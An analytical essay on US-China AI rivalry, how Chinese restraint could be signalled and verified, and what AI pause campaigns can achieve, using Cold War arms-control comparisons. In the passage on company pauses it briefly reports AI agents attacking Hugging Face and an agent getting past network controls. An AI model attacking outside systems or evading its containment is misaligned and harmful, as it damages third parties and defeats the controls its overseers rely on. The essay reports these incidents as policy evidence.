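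Xi may have signalled a little restraint by continuing to ask for cooperation in the week of the new chip rules, instead of walking out as Moscow did over the Pershings. But he had other reasons to keep the meeting friendly, because he was the host and the truce in the US-China trade war was due to expire on 10 January 2027. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug alongside unresolved disputes over chips. Veja reported that the details of the incident channel were still to come.

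### Limits Beijing did not choose, and some that it did

Chinese laboratories do operate under severe limits, but the most important is a shortage of computing power. Remler says that the heads of top Chinese laboratories have complained openly about the shortage, and that some have said they may never catch up with the Americans. Money is short too. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI was then worth nearly $800 billion, while the leading listed Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry that is working around the shortage of computing power, partly through hardware and open models.

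Some American observers see China's lag as a deliberate strategy. Chinese companies concentrate on using AI in factories, robotics and other industries, and Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says that Beijing believes in "multiple races" where Washington sees one. Remler replies that the lag is not a strategic choice. Even if Kennedy is right, China has only chosen to spend its money on factory robots rather than AGI, and has not promised to leave AGI alone if it becomes affordable.

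Beijing has also held back from buying some chips Washington would let it have. As of May 2026, it had not approved shipments of the H200, a second-tier Nvidia processor, and Trump said China "chose not to" buy because it wanted to develop its own. In November, Bessent still saw "a paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China's own chips were probably many years behind.

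Refusing the H200 is the biggest sacrifice Beijing is known to have made in limiting its own AI development, since Chinese laboratories are desperate for computing power and the government is turning some down. But the size of the sacrifice does not make it a signal of restraint, because a government that meant to keep racing would also want chips that Washington could not cut off, and might accept a few slow years to get them. A cautious China and an ambitious one are about equally likely to refuse the H200, so the refusal gives Washington no reason to change its mind about which it faces.

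In August 2025, Zhang Kailin of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, said that the government would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" in AI. According to Fortune (2025), the aim was to stop provinces from copying one another and wasting investment. The policy would make China's AI effort more efficient if it works, so the promise is not a sign of restraint.

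Domestic safety rules are harder to judge as evidence of restraint, because a government can regulate AI products strictly to protect public order and still want the most capable models for itself. The test is whether a rule would ever stop a laboratory from training a more capable model. Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, assumes that China is not trying to slow AI research, and finds this puzzling in a state that routinely censors video games. That degree of control suggests China would have one advantage in a pause, since few people would doubt that Beijing could make its own companies obey an order to stop. However, it would have more trouble proving to foreigners that it had given the order.

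| Chinese conduct | Kind | What it cost China | Value as a signal of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Talk | Nothing | None |
| Pledge on nuclear command, November 2024 | Pledge | Very little | Weak |
| World AI organisation, proposed 2025 | Talk | Nothing; it could add influence | None |
| Curb on "disorderly competition", August 2025 | Economic policy | Some local projects | None |
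| Shortage of advanced chips | Imposed by Washington | A great deal | None, because Beijing did not choose it |
| Few H200 orders, 2026 | Chosen, for self-sufficiency | Computing power in the short run | None or almost none |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Agreement | Little until China has to report an accident | Weak, but could grow |
| Liu Chong's article | Expert opinion | Nothing | Weak |
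| Xi's call and the unwritten military pledge, November 2026 | Talk | Nothing yet | Weak |

The table shows no limit that Beijing placed on the capability of Chinese AI for the sake of safety, but foreigners might not notice such a limit if it existed. Sheehan describes a suspicion among American AI specialists that China's talk of practical applications hides an AGI programme "in the mountains somewhere", but they could also be overlooking restraint. The New Indian Express column observes that, from outside, a data centre training its own successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. A laboratory's decision to cancel a dangerous training run would be just as hard to detect.

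### Why a pause suits the side that trails

If Xi endorsed a worldwide pause, Washington would have good reason to discount his endorsement, because a pause would stop the United States while it was ahead and China was losing. It would also give China time to improve its chips, since an agreement on training might not cover them. Remler's colleagues in government worry about a pattern that the Los Angeles Times describes in earlier negotiations over trade and cybersecurity, in which Beijing claimed to be behind and won concessions that Washington later regretted.

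If China endorsed a mutual pause while trailing in AI, the endorsement would be weak evidence that it would keep to one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Washington sees a 20 per cent chance that the Chinese government is sincere, meaning that it would keep to a pause. Suppose also that 95 per cent of sincere governments in China's position would endorse a pause, and 85 per cent of insincere ones. Out of 100 possible Chinese governments, 19 of the 20 sincere ones and 68 of the 80 insincere ones would then endorse it. The chance that a government that did so was sincere would be 19 out of 87, or about 22 per cent, which is only two points above Washington's original estimate.

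If China alone stopped its largest training runs and let inspectors confirm it, it would fall further behind American companies that carried on. Perhaps half of the sincere governments would accept this, and only 5 per cent of the insincere ones. That would leave ten sincere governments and four insincere ones, raising the chance of sincerity to 71 per cent. The sacrifice would make the signal more convincing, but it is a great deal to ask of the weaker side.

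A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which the New Indian Express column summarises, makes a related point by modelling a race between a leader and a laggard. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and how sure they are that there is a prize. In the first case both pause, and in the second both race. In the third, both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. A laggard might speak in favour of a pause in three of these four cases, including the one in which it intends to cheat, so the leader cannot tell from its statements which case applies.

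The column concludes from the model that the laggard stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, not when its supply of chips falls. If that holds outside the model, Beijing's alarm over Mythos is more encouraging than any of its proposals for world governance. A government that fears for itself has a reason to keep to a pause even if it does not trust the United States.

A Chinese pause could still be evidence of restraint even though China is behind. McGuire thinks that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and a government that believed this would be giving up that chance if it stopped. Being ahead did not help Gorbachev, whose halt to nuclear testing Reagan dismissed as the move of a side that already led. Officials who distrust an offer can find reasons to discount it whether the side making it is ahead or behind.

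### Restraint and the chip controls

China's response is that Washington is asking it for restraint while already imposing limits on it. In January 2025 Guo accused the United States of "abusing export controls to maliciously suppress China" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*, 2025). The language is propagandistic, but the complaint has substance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* calls the Biden administration's policy a containment strategy and traces it partly to the belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute puts China's question fairly: if Washington wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

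Supporters of the controls reply that if Beijing cannot be trusted with the most capable models, slowing China down by denying it chips is safer than relying on a promise. Anthropic argues on its website that tighter controls and action against distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. A larger lead would let American companies slow down for longer without falling behind.

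But the American lead would also make Chinese restraint harder to recognise. The further China falls behind, the less it gives up by agreeing to a pause, and the more easily Washington can dismiss the agreement as a tactic of the losing side. A commentary by LawAI argues that the closer a race for a powerful military technology is, the more sense a truce makes for both sides, because it preserves the existing balance. A close race is more dangerous while it lasts, and that argument alone would not persuade an American president to give up an advantage. Still, China would give much stronger evidence of its intentions by stopping when it was nearly level than by stopping when it was two years behind.

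Washington could also use the controls in bargaining, as it used the Pershings, but only if it offers to lift them. In the interview where he described the accord on military AI, Bessent said that the United States must stay ahead and that it was curtailing China's remote access to chips. Like the officials who wanted the Pershings for their own sake, he treated the controls as worth keeping, so Beijing has little reason to expect that restraint would get them lifted.

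## What AI pause campaigns can do before China moves

On Saturday 14 November 2026, five days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a treaty between the United States and China. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports that the organisers, a group called Stop The AI Race, had arranged rallies in some 20 cities at once. A critic could tell the demonstrators that they were wasting their time, for three reasons:

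- Washington will not slow its AI development alone.
- Washington would drop its objection only if it could see China holding back.
- Western campaigners cannot make China hold back.

If all of this is true, pause campaigns can do nothing useful until a Chinese Gorbachev turns up.

### What the campaigns ask for

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, founded Stop The AI Race. By his count, nearly 200 people joined his march in March 2026. About 400 came in July, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), although Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gives a lower figure. The only demand on the group's website at that point was that the head of every major laboratory promise to pause frontier development if every other major laboratory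 in the world credibly did the same.

By November the group was urging Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had published a draft agreement in May, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. About 100 people marched in Paris. Yeni Şafak reports that Pause AI UK drew hundreds in London the same month, after more than 300 in February. In October 1983 half a million people demonstrated in Bonn alone, more than 3,000 times the San Francisco crowd.

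An online petition, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, may reach more people than the marches do. The video makers backing it have more than 300 million subscribers between them, though those subscribers do not necessarily support it. The petition calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The petition cites a poll in which 68 per cent backed a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Support for the Freeze was at a similar level in 1982, but it collapsed when pollsters mentioned a Soviet advantage.

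Most of these campaigners do not want the United States to stop alone. Zack Davis, a former software engineer who attended the San Francisco rally, told AFP that if only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI would take the lead, and if only the United States slowed down, China would (via enikos.gr). The campaigners accept much of what their critics say about China, and they propose a treaty in response. Forsberg made the Freeze bilateral for a similar reason. But a treaty also needs Xi's agreement, so it depends on Beijing more than anything else a campaign could demand.

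### Whether Washington would slow down alone

Trump has given campaigners very little to hope for. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump told a conference that the danger was "a hoax" and that robots would not take over the world. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* describes a Congress too divided to act on its own. Trump also said that China would benefit most if the United States slowed down, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*. CBS News reported that when Xi left Washington later that month, Trump told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Trump opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology at a meeting Xi chaired in Shenzhen, according to The Daily Jagran (2026).

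ChinaTalk's May 2024 essay *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* called it "absurd" to think that either country would voluntarily restrain its AI development before the technology reached an obvious plateau.

American companies have nonetheless paused some of their work without waiting for China. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent had got past network controls, OpenAI said it would pause all other training that used tools for its most capable models. These pauses show that some American developers will slow down while Chinese ones carry on. They are weak evidence about what Washington would do, because the companies chose them, set their terms and could end them at will. Beijing can also learn little from them about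 American intentions, since a company that meant to win the race would also stop to fix a system it could not control.

The pauses do suggest a way campaigners could get restraint that does not depend on China. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy for Trump, responded to Amodei by telling the companies to slow down if they were frightened and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He meant it as a rebuke, and he suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals. But he added that the companies would face enormous liability claims if their products enabled a seriously damaging cyberattack. If he is right, a law that made those claims easier to win would give every American AI company a financial reason to be cautious, whatever Chinese laboratories did.

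Voluntary cooperation between the companies is not a good substitute for such a law. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Two firms in the same city that could not quite agree to test products anyone can use are unlikely to police a halt in secret research by themselves. More than 1,300 employees of the leading companies have asked the government to make a slowdown possible, arguing that no company can stop alone.

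Protest has sometimes made governments hold back a profitable technology that their competitors kept using. Around 1999, European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops, although American farmers kept planting them. In *Go Mobilize*, Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has taken part in several AI protests, used that case to ask whether protest could bring about an AI pause led by the United States alone. The case shows that governments can resist commercial competition for years. But no European government thought that falling behind in maize would put it at a rival's mercy, whereas Trump talks about AI as a contest with one winner.

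Congress may become a little more receptive. Ng notes that Republicans lost ground in the November 2026 midterms, and in the 1980s the House took up a test ban that the president opposed. But the losses do not show that voters wanted slower AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) also quotes a Chinese scholar who thought they had not changed Trump's approach to China.

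### Whether governments in the 1980s waited for Moscow

Western governments often moved before the Soviet Union did. Congress capped the MX, the Dutch government postponed its cruise missiles, and Reagan softened his language while the Soviet delegation was still absent from Geneva.

Western governments made only limited concessions before Moscow did, though. President Bush's much larger cuts in short-range weapons came only in 1991, when the Soviet Union was close to collapse. No Western government that had already received the Euromissiles sent them back before Moscow agreed to scrap its own missiles. By analogy, Washington might require AI companies to report accidents or open their laboratories to outside evaluators without any Chinese concession, but it would be much less likely to make them stop training their best models.

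Visible Chinese restraint might not be enough to get the United States to halt either. Reagan kept testing throughout the Soviet moratorium. Trump has given several reasons for refusing to slow down, and a Chinese halt would answer only his complaint that China would benefit. He also considers the danger a hoax, calls the technology "almost completely good" and wants to keep his lead, so a Chinese halt would not persuade him. In the terms of the worked example about the test moratorium, he values mutual restraint too little for any signal to sway him. A Chinese halt could still matter in Congress, where opponents of a pause would lose their simplest argument.

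Harrison estimates that protest in the 1980s raised the probability of Reagan's shift on nuclear weapons by 20 to 40 percentage points, and that of the later treaties by 5 to 15. These figures are subjective, and he spent only a few hours on each historical case. His original definition of protest's influence assumed that the outcome was certain once people protested, which exaggerates their effect, and he changed it after a reader objected. He also describes Reagan's shift as a move towards a nuclear freeze, but Reagan never made such a move.

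The gap between the two estimates is more informative than their size, because it fits the documents. Protest had a clearer effect on what Reagan said and offered than on what he and Gorbachev finally signed, as we would expect of any agreement that needs two governments. Suppose protest makes Washington 30 percentage points more likely to want a treaty but has no effect on Moscow, which is ready for one in one case out of three. The chance of a treaty then rises by 10 points. The 30 and the 10 match the midpoints of Harrison's two ranges. If Beijing were ready in one case out of ten, the same 30-point rise in Washington would increase the chance of a treaty by three points.

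Given such figures, campaigning for a treaty does not look worth the effort unless one counts the gains along the way. David Meyer, who studies protest movements, concludes that nuclear protest worked "sometimes, somewhat, for a while". He thinks it encouraged caution and made the arms race a little less threatening, though protesters usually got much less than they demanded.

### What could reach Beijing

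Independent campaigners have almost no room to organise in China, so Western ideas about AI risk have to reach the country through officials and experts. One encouraging Cold War example involved officials rather than marches. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to give up missile defences. Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and aggression was not. Five years later their governments signed the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences. By then Soviet leaders had other reasons to change their position, including the cost of competing to build defences, but they had already heard the argument for limiting them.

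Similar contacts exist on AI. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe unofficial talks that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held since 2019, and credit them with helping to prepare the official meeting in Geneva in 2024. That meeting went badly, so the talks helped bring the governments together but could not get them to agree. The talks have continued, and this year they contributed to a Brookings report on the risks of terrorists and other private groups using AI.

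Misuse by such groups is probably an easier subject for Beijing than a pause. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. A Chinese laboratory that fixed this would give up almost nothing, so the fix would be a weak signal. But foreigners could verify it by testing the model themselves, without inspectors, which they can't do for most claims about Chinese AI.

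These contacts can survive only if scientists are able to meet, and American sanctions have made that harder. In 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main academic conferences on AI, said they would not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions, which include several major Chinese ones. They eventually backed down, but many Chinese scholars said they would boycott the conference anyway, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders brought Chinese and American researchers together for a public forum, which took some courage because politicians who favour cooperation fear being attacked for it. Campaigners could defend such meetings in Washington, where their opinion counts, with much less effort than organising a march.

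Petitions are a weaker channel. The superintelligence statement of October 2025, which Team Human endorses, calls for a ban on building smarter-than-human AI until the public accepts it and scientists agree that developers can build it safely. Signatures from prominent Chinese scientists help show that the worry is not an American invention. They reveal little about the Chinese government's position, because the government can let scientists sign without adopting their view. Velikhov mattered in the 1980s because Gorbachev listened to him, and campaigners cannot tell which Chinese signatory, if any, Xi will listen to.

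Evidence of danger has probably moved Beijing more than argument has. Matt Sheehan, cited by MacCarthy and Schonander, thinks China is taking the risks more seriously, and points to a realistic assessment of the weaknesses of Chinese models published by a key advisory committee. Mythos frightened Chinese officials, and the attack on Hugging Face gave them another reason to worry. They could learn from it because the companies disclosed it. American campaigners can press for a law requiring laboratories to publish such accidents promptly, so that Beijing as well as the American public would learn of them.

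Such a law would also do more than the companies' promises to meet the demand in Chinese state media for proof that American laboratories have to follow safety rules. It could also help with the new incident channel. The White House announcement of the channel, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), does not define an incident. A domestic reporting law would have to define one, and negotiators could start from that definition. The law would give Chinese officials who want caution better evidence and take away one of their opponents' excuses, though it would not force China to hold back.

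### How AI differs from the missiles

In the 1980s the Soviet Union made most of the concessions. On AI, the United States is ahead, by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" in Trump's estimate, so it could be the first to give something up as a sign of good faith without falling behind. Suppose the lead is twelve months and American laboratories stop their largest training runs for three months, with outside inspectors present. Even if China kept going at full speed, the United States would be nine months ahead. It might keep more of its lead than that, because Chinese developers who train on the output of American models would have nothing new to copy. Osgood would have approved of a step that small. By Kydd's standard it would be more persuasive than a plan to slow down only as far as the lead allows, because the United States would be giving up part of its lead.

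Beijing might still dismiss an American pause. American officials found reasons to discount the Soviet moratorium, and Chinese officials could say that the Americans had paused only because their systems were out of control. But if Beijing believed that the leading laboratories had stopped out of fear, it would have a reason to examine its own laboratories.

Private ownership of AI changes what protest can achieve at home. Congress limited the MX by refusing to pay for it, so opponents only had to block funding. AI companies raise their own money and can keep training if Congress does nothing. Campaigners therefore need a new law, which the president can veto. They may have more success opposing data centres, which need land, electricity and usually local permission, just as the MX needed desert land in Utah and Nevada. Trump has already complained of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data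 centres. Local opposition could delay construction, but a company refused in one county can try another, and delay alone does not make a model safer.

Companies can also act faster than governments. Three or four AI laboratories could stop most frontier training in the United States within days, whereas no American missile contractor could have halted the arms race. Laboratory staff have more influence over their employers than marchers do, since a laboratory can ignore 150 people outside but cannot easily replace its senior researchers. Trazzi's original demand on the companies therefore looks more promising than his demand for a treaty, at least until Trump or his successor takes more interest in one.

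The money at stake makes the campaigners' task harder. A Pershing II brought in no revenue once the army had bought it, and few West Germans would have missed it. Millions of people use AI systems, and many have savings in the companies that make them. Trazzi's proposal reduces this problem by leaving existing systems in use while developers stop training larger ones and move researchers to narrower applications and safety work. The Freeze similarly would have stopped new weapons and left the old ones in place for the time being. But investors have valued the companies on future models rather than present ones, and they would fight a halt harder than any contractor fought the INF Treaty.

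The missiles were also a mature technology. ChinaTalk points out that during the Cold War a new capability usually took about a decade to reach the battlefield, whereas AI developers produce new ones every few months. Negotiators in 1987 could count launchers whose range and purpose they had known for years. If an AI treaty defined dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, a smaller model might be able to do the same things a year later.

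Campaigners may also have much less time than the anti-nuclear movement did. Seven years passed between the first appeal for European Nuclear Disarmament and the INF Treaty, while Amodei gave a timeline of six to twelve months when he warned about a swarm of agents. Predictions about technology are often wrong, but if his is even roughly right, a campaign that needs seven years will be too late. A fast-moving technology will probably also produce frightening accidents sooner, and an organised movement can use them. Small, frequent marches make more sense as preparation for such accidents than as an attempt to change Trump's mind.

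AI safety advocates disagree about whether to build a mass movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a community that has mostly worked behind the scenes and a group of activists who would rather copy the climate movement. It also reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat by a member of another group, Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. The experience of the 1980s supports using both experts and crowds. Physicists and physicians reached Moscow, where marchers had little influence, while marches and ballots worried the White House and the allied governments. A credible threat of violence would endanger both kinds of work by making it easier for officials to shun everyone associated with the cause.

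### A promise to stop if China stops

Campaigners could ask every candidate for Congress and the presidency, and the head of every AI company, to promise that the United States would match a verified Chinese halt. American politicians who are certain that China will never slow down should find that promise easy to make. The zero option began as the same kind of safe offer, and by 1987 Washington could not easily withdraw it.

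Company leaders have come close to such a promise. When Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked about a collective pause in January 2026, he answered "I think so." Trump would probably refuse to go that far. But a politician who refused would be admitting that China's behaviour was not the real obstacle. Campaigners could then argue about the real one, whether that was disbelief in the danger or a wish for a permanent lead.

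The promise would have to specify what counts as a halt. Reagan said the Soviet moratorium gave nothing up, and a president could as easily say that a Chinese laboratory had paused because it was short of chips. The House avoided some of this problem in 1986 by writing its conditions into the measure. An AI version would need to state what size of training run must stop, which data centres inspectors could enter and how long both sides would pause. Technical experts could draft these terms now, without permission from either government. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only a partial model, because its inspectors mainly check countries that have no nuclear weapons. A US-China agreement would have to let inspectors into the two leading powers, as the INF Treaty did.

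Beijing would learn little from the promise by itself, because anyone can make a promise they don't yet have to keep. It would matter mainly in Washington, where the president would find it politically harder to refuse to respond if China did stop. A weaker Chinese signal might then be enough to get a response.

The zero option is also a warning about such promises. After Reagan made the offer, the protesters saw no results for six years. A government could promise to match any Chinese pause and feel more justified in racing until then. The world survived the wait for a missile treaty, but the years spent waiting for China may be the most dangerous ones for AI. Campaigners would therefore be unwise to accept the promise in place of accident reporting, outside evaluators and liability, which would reduce the risk even if China never acted.
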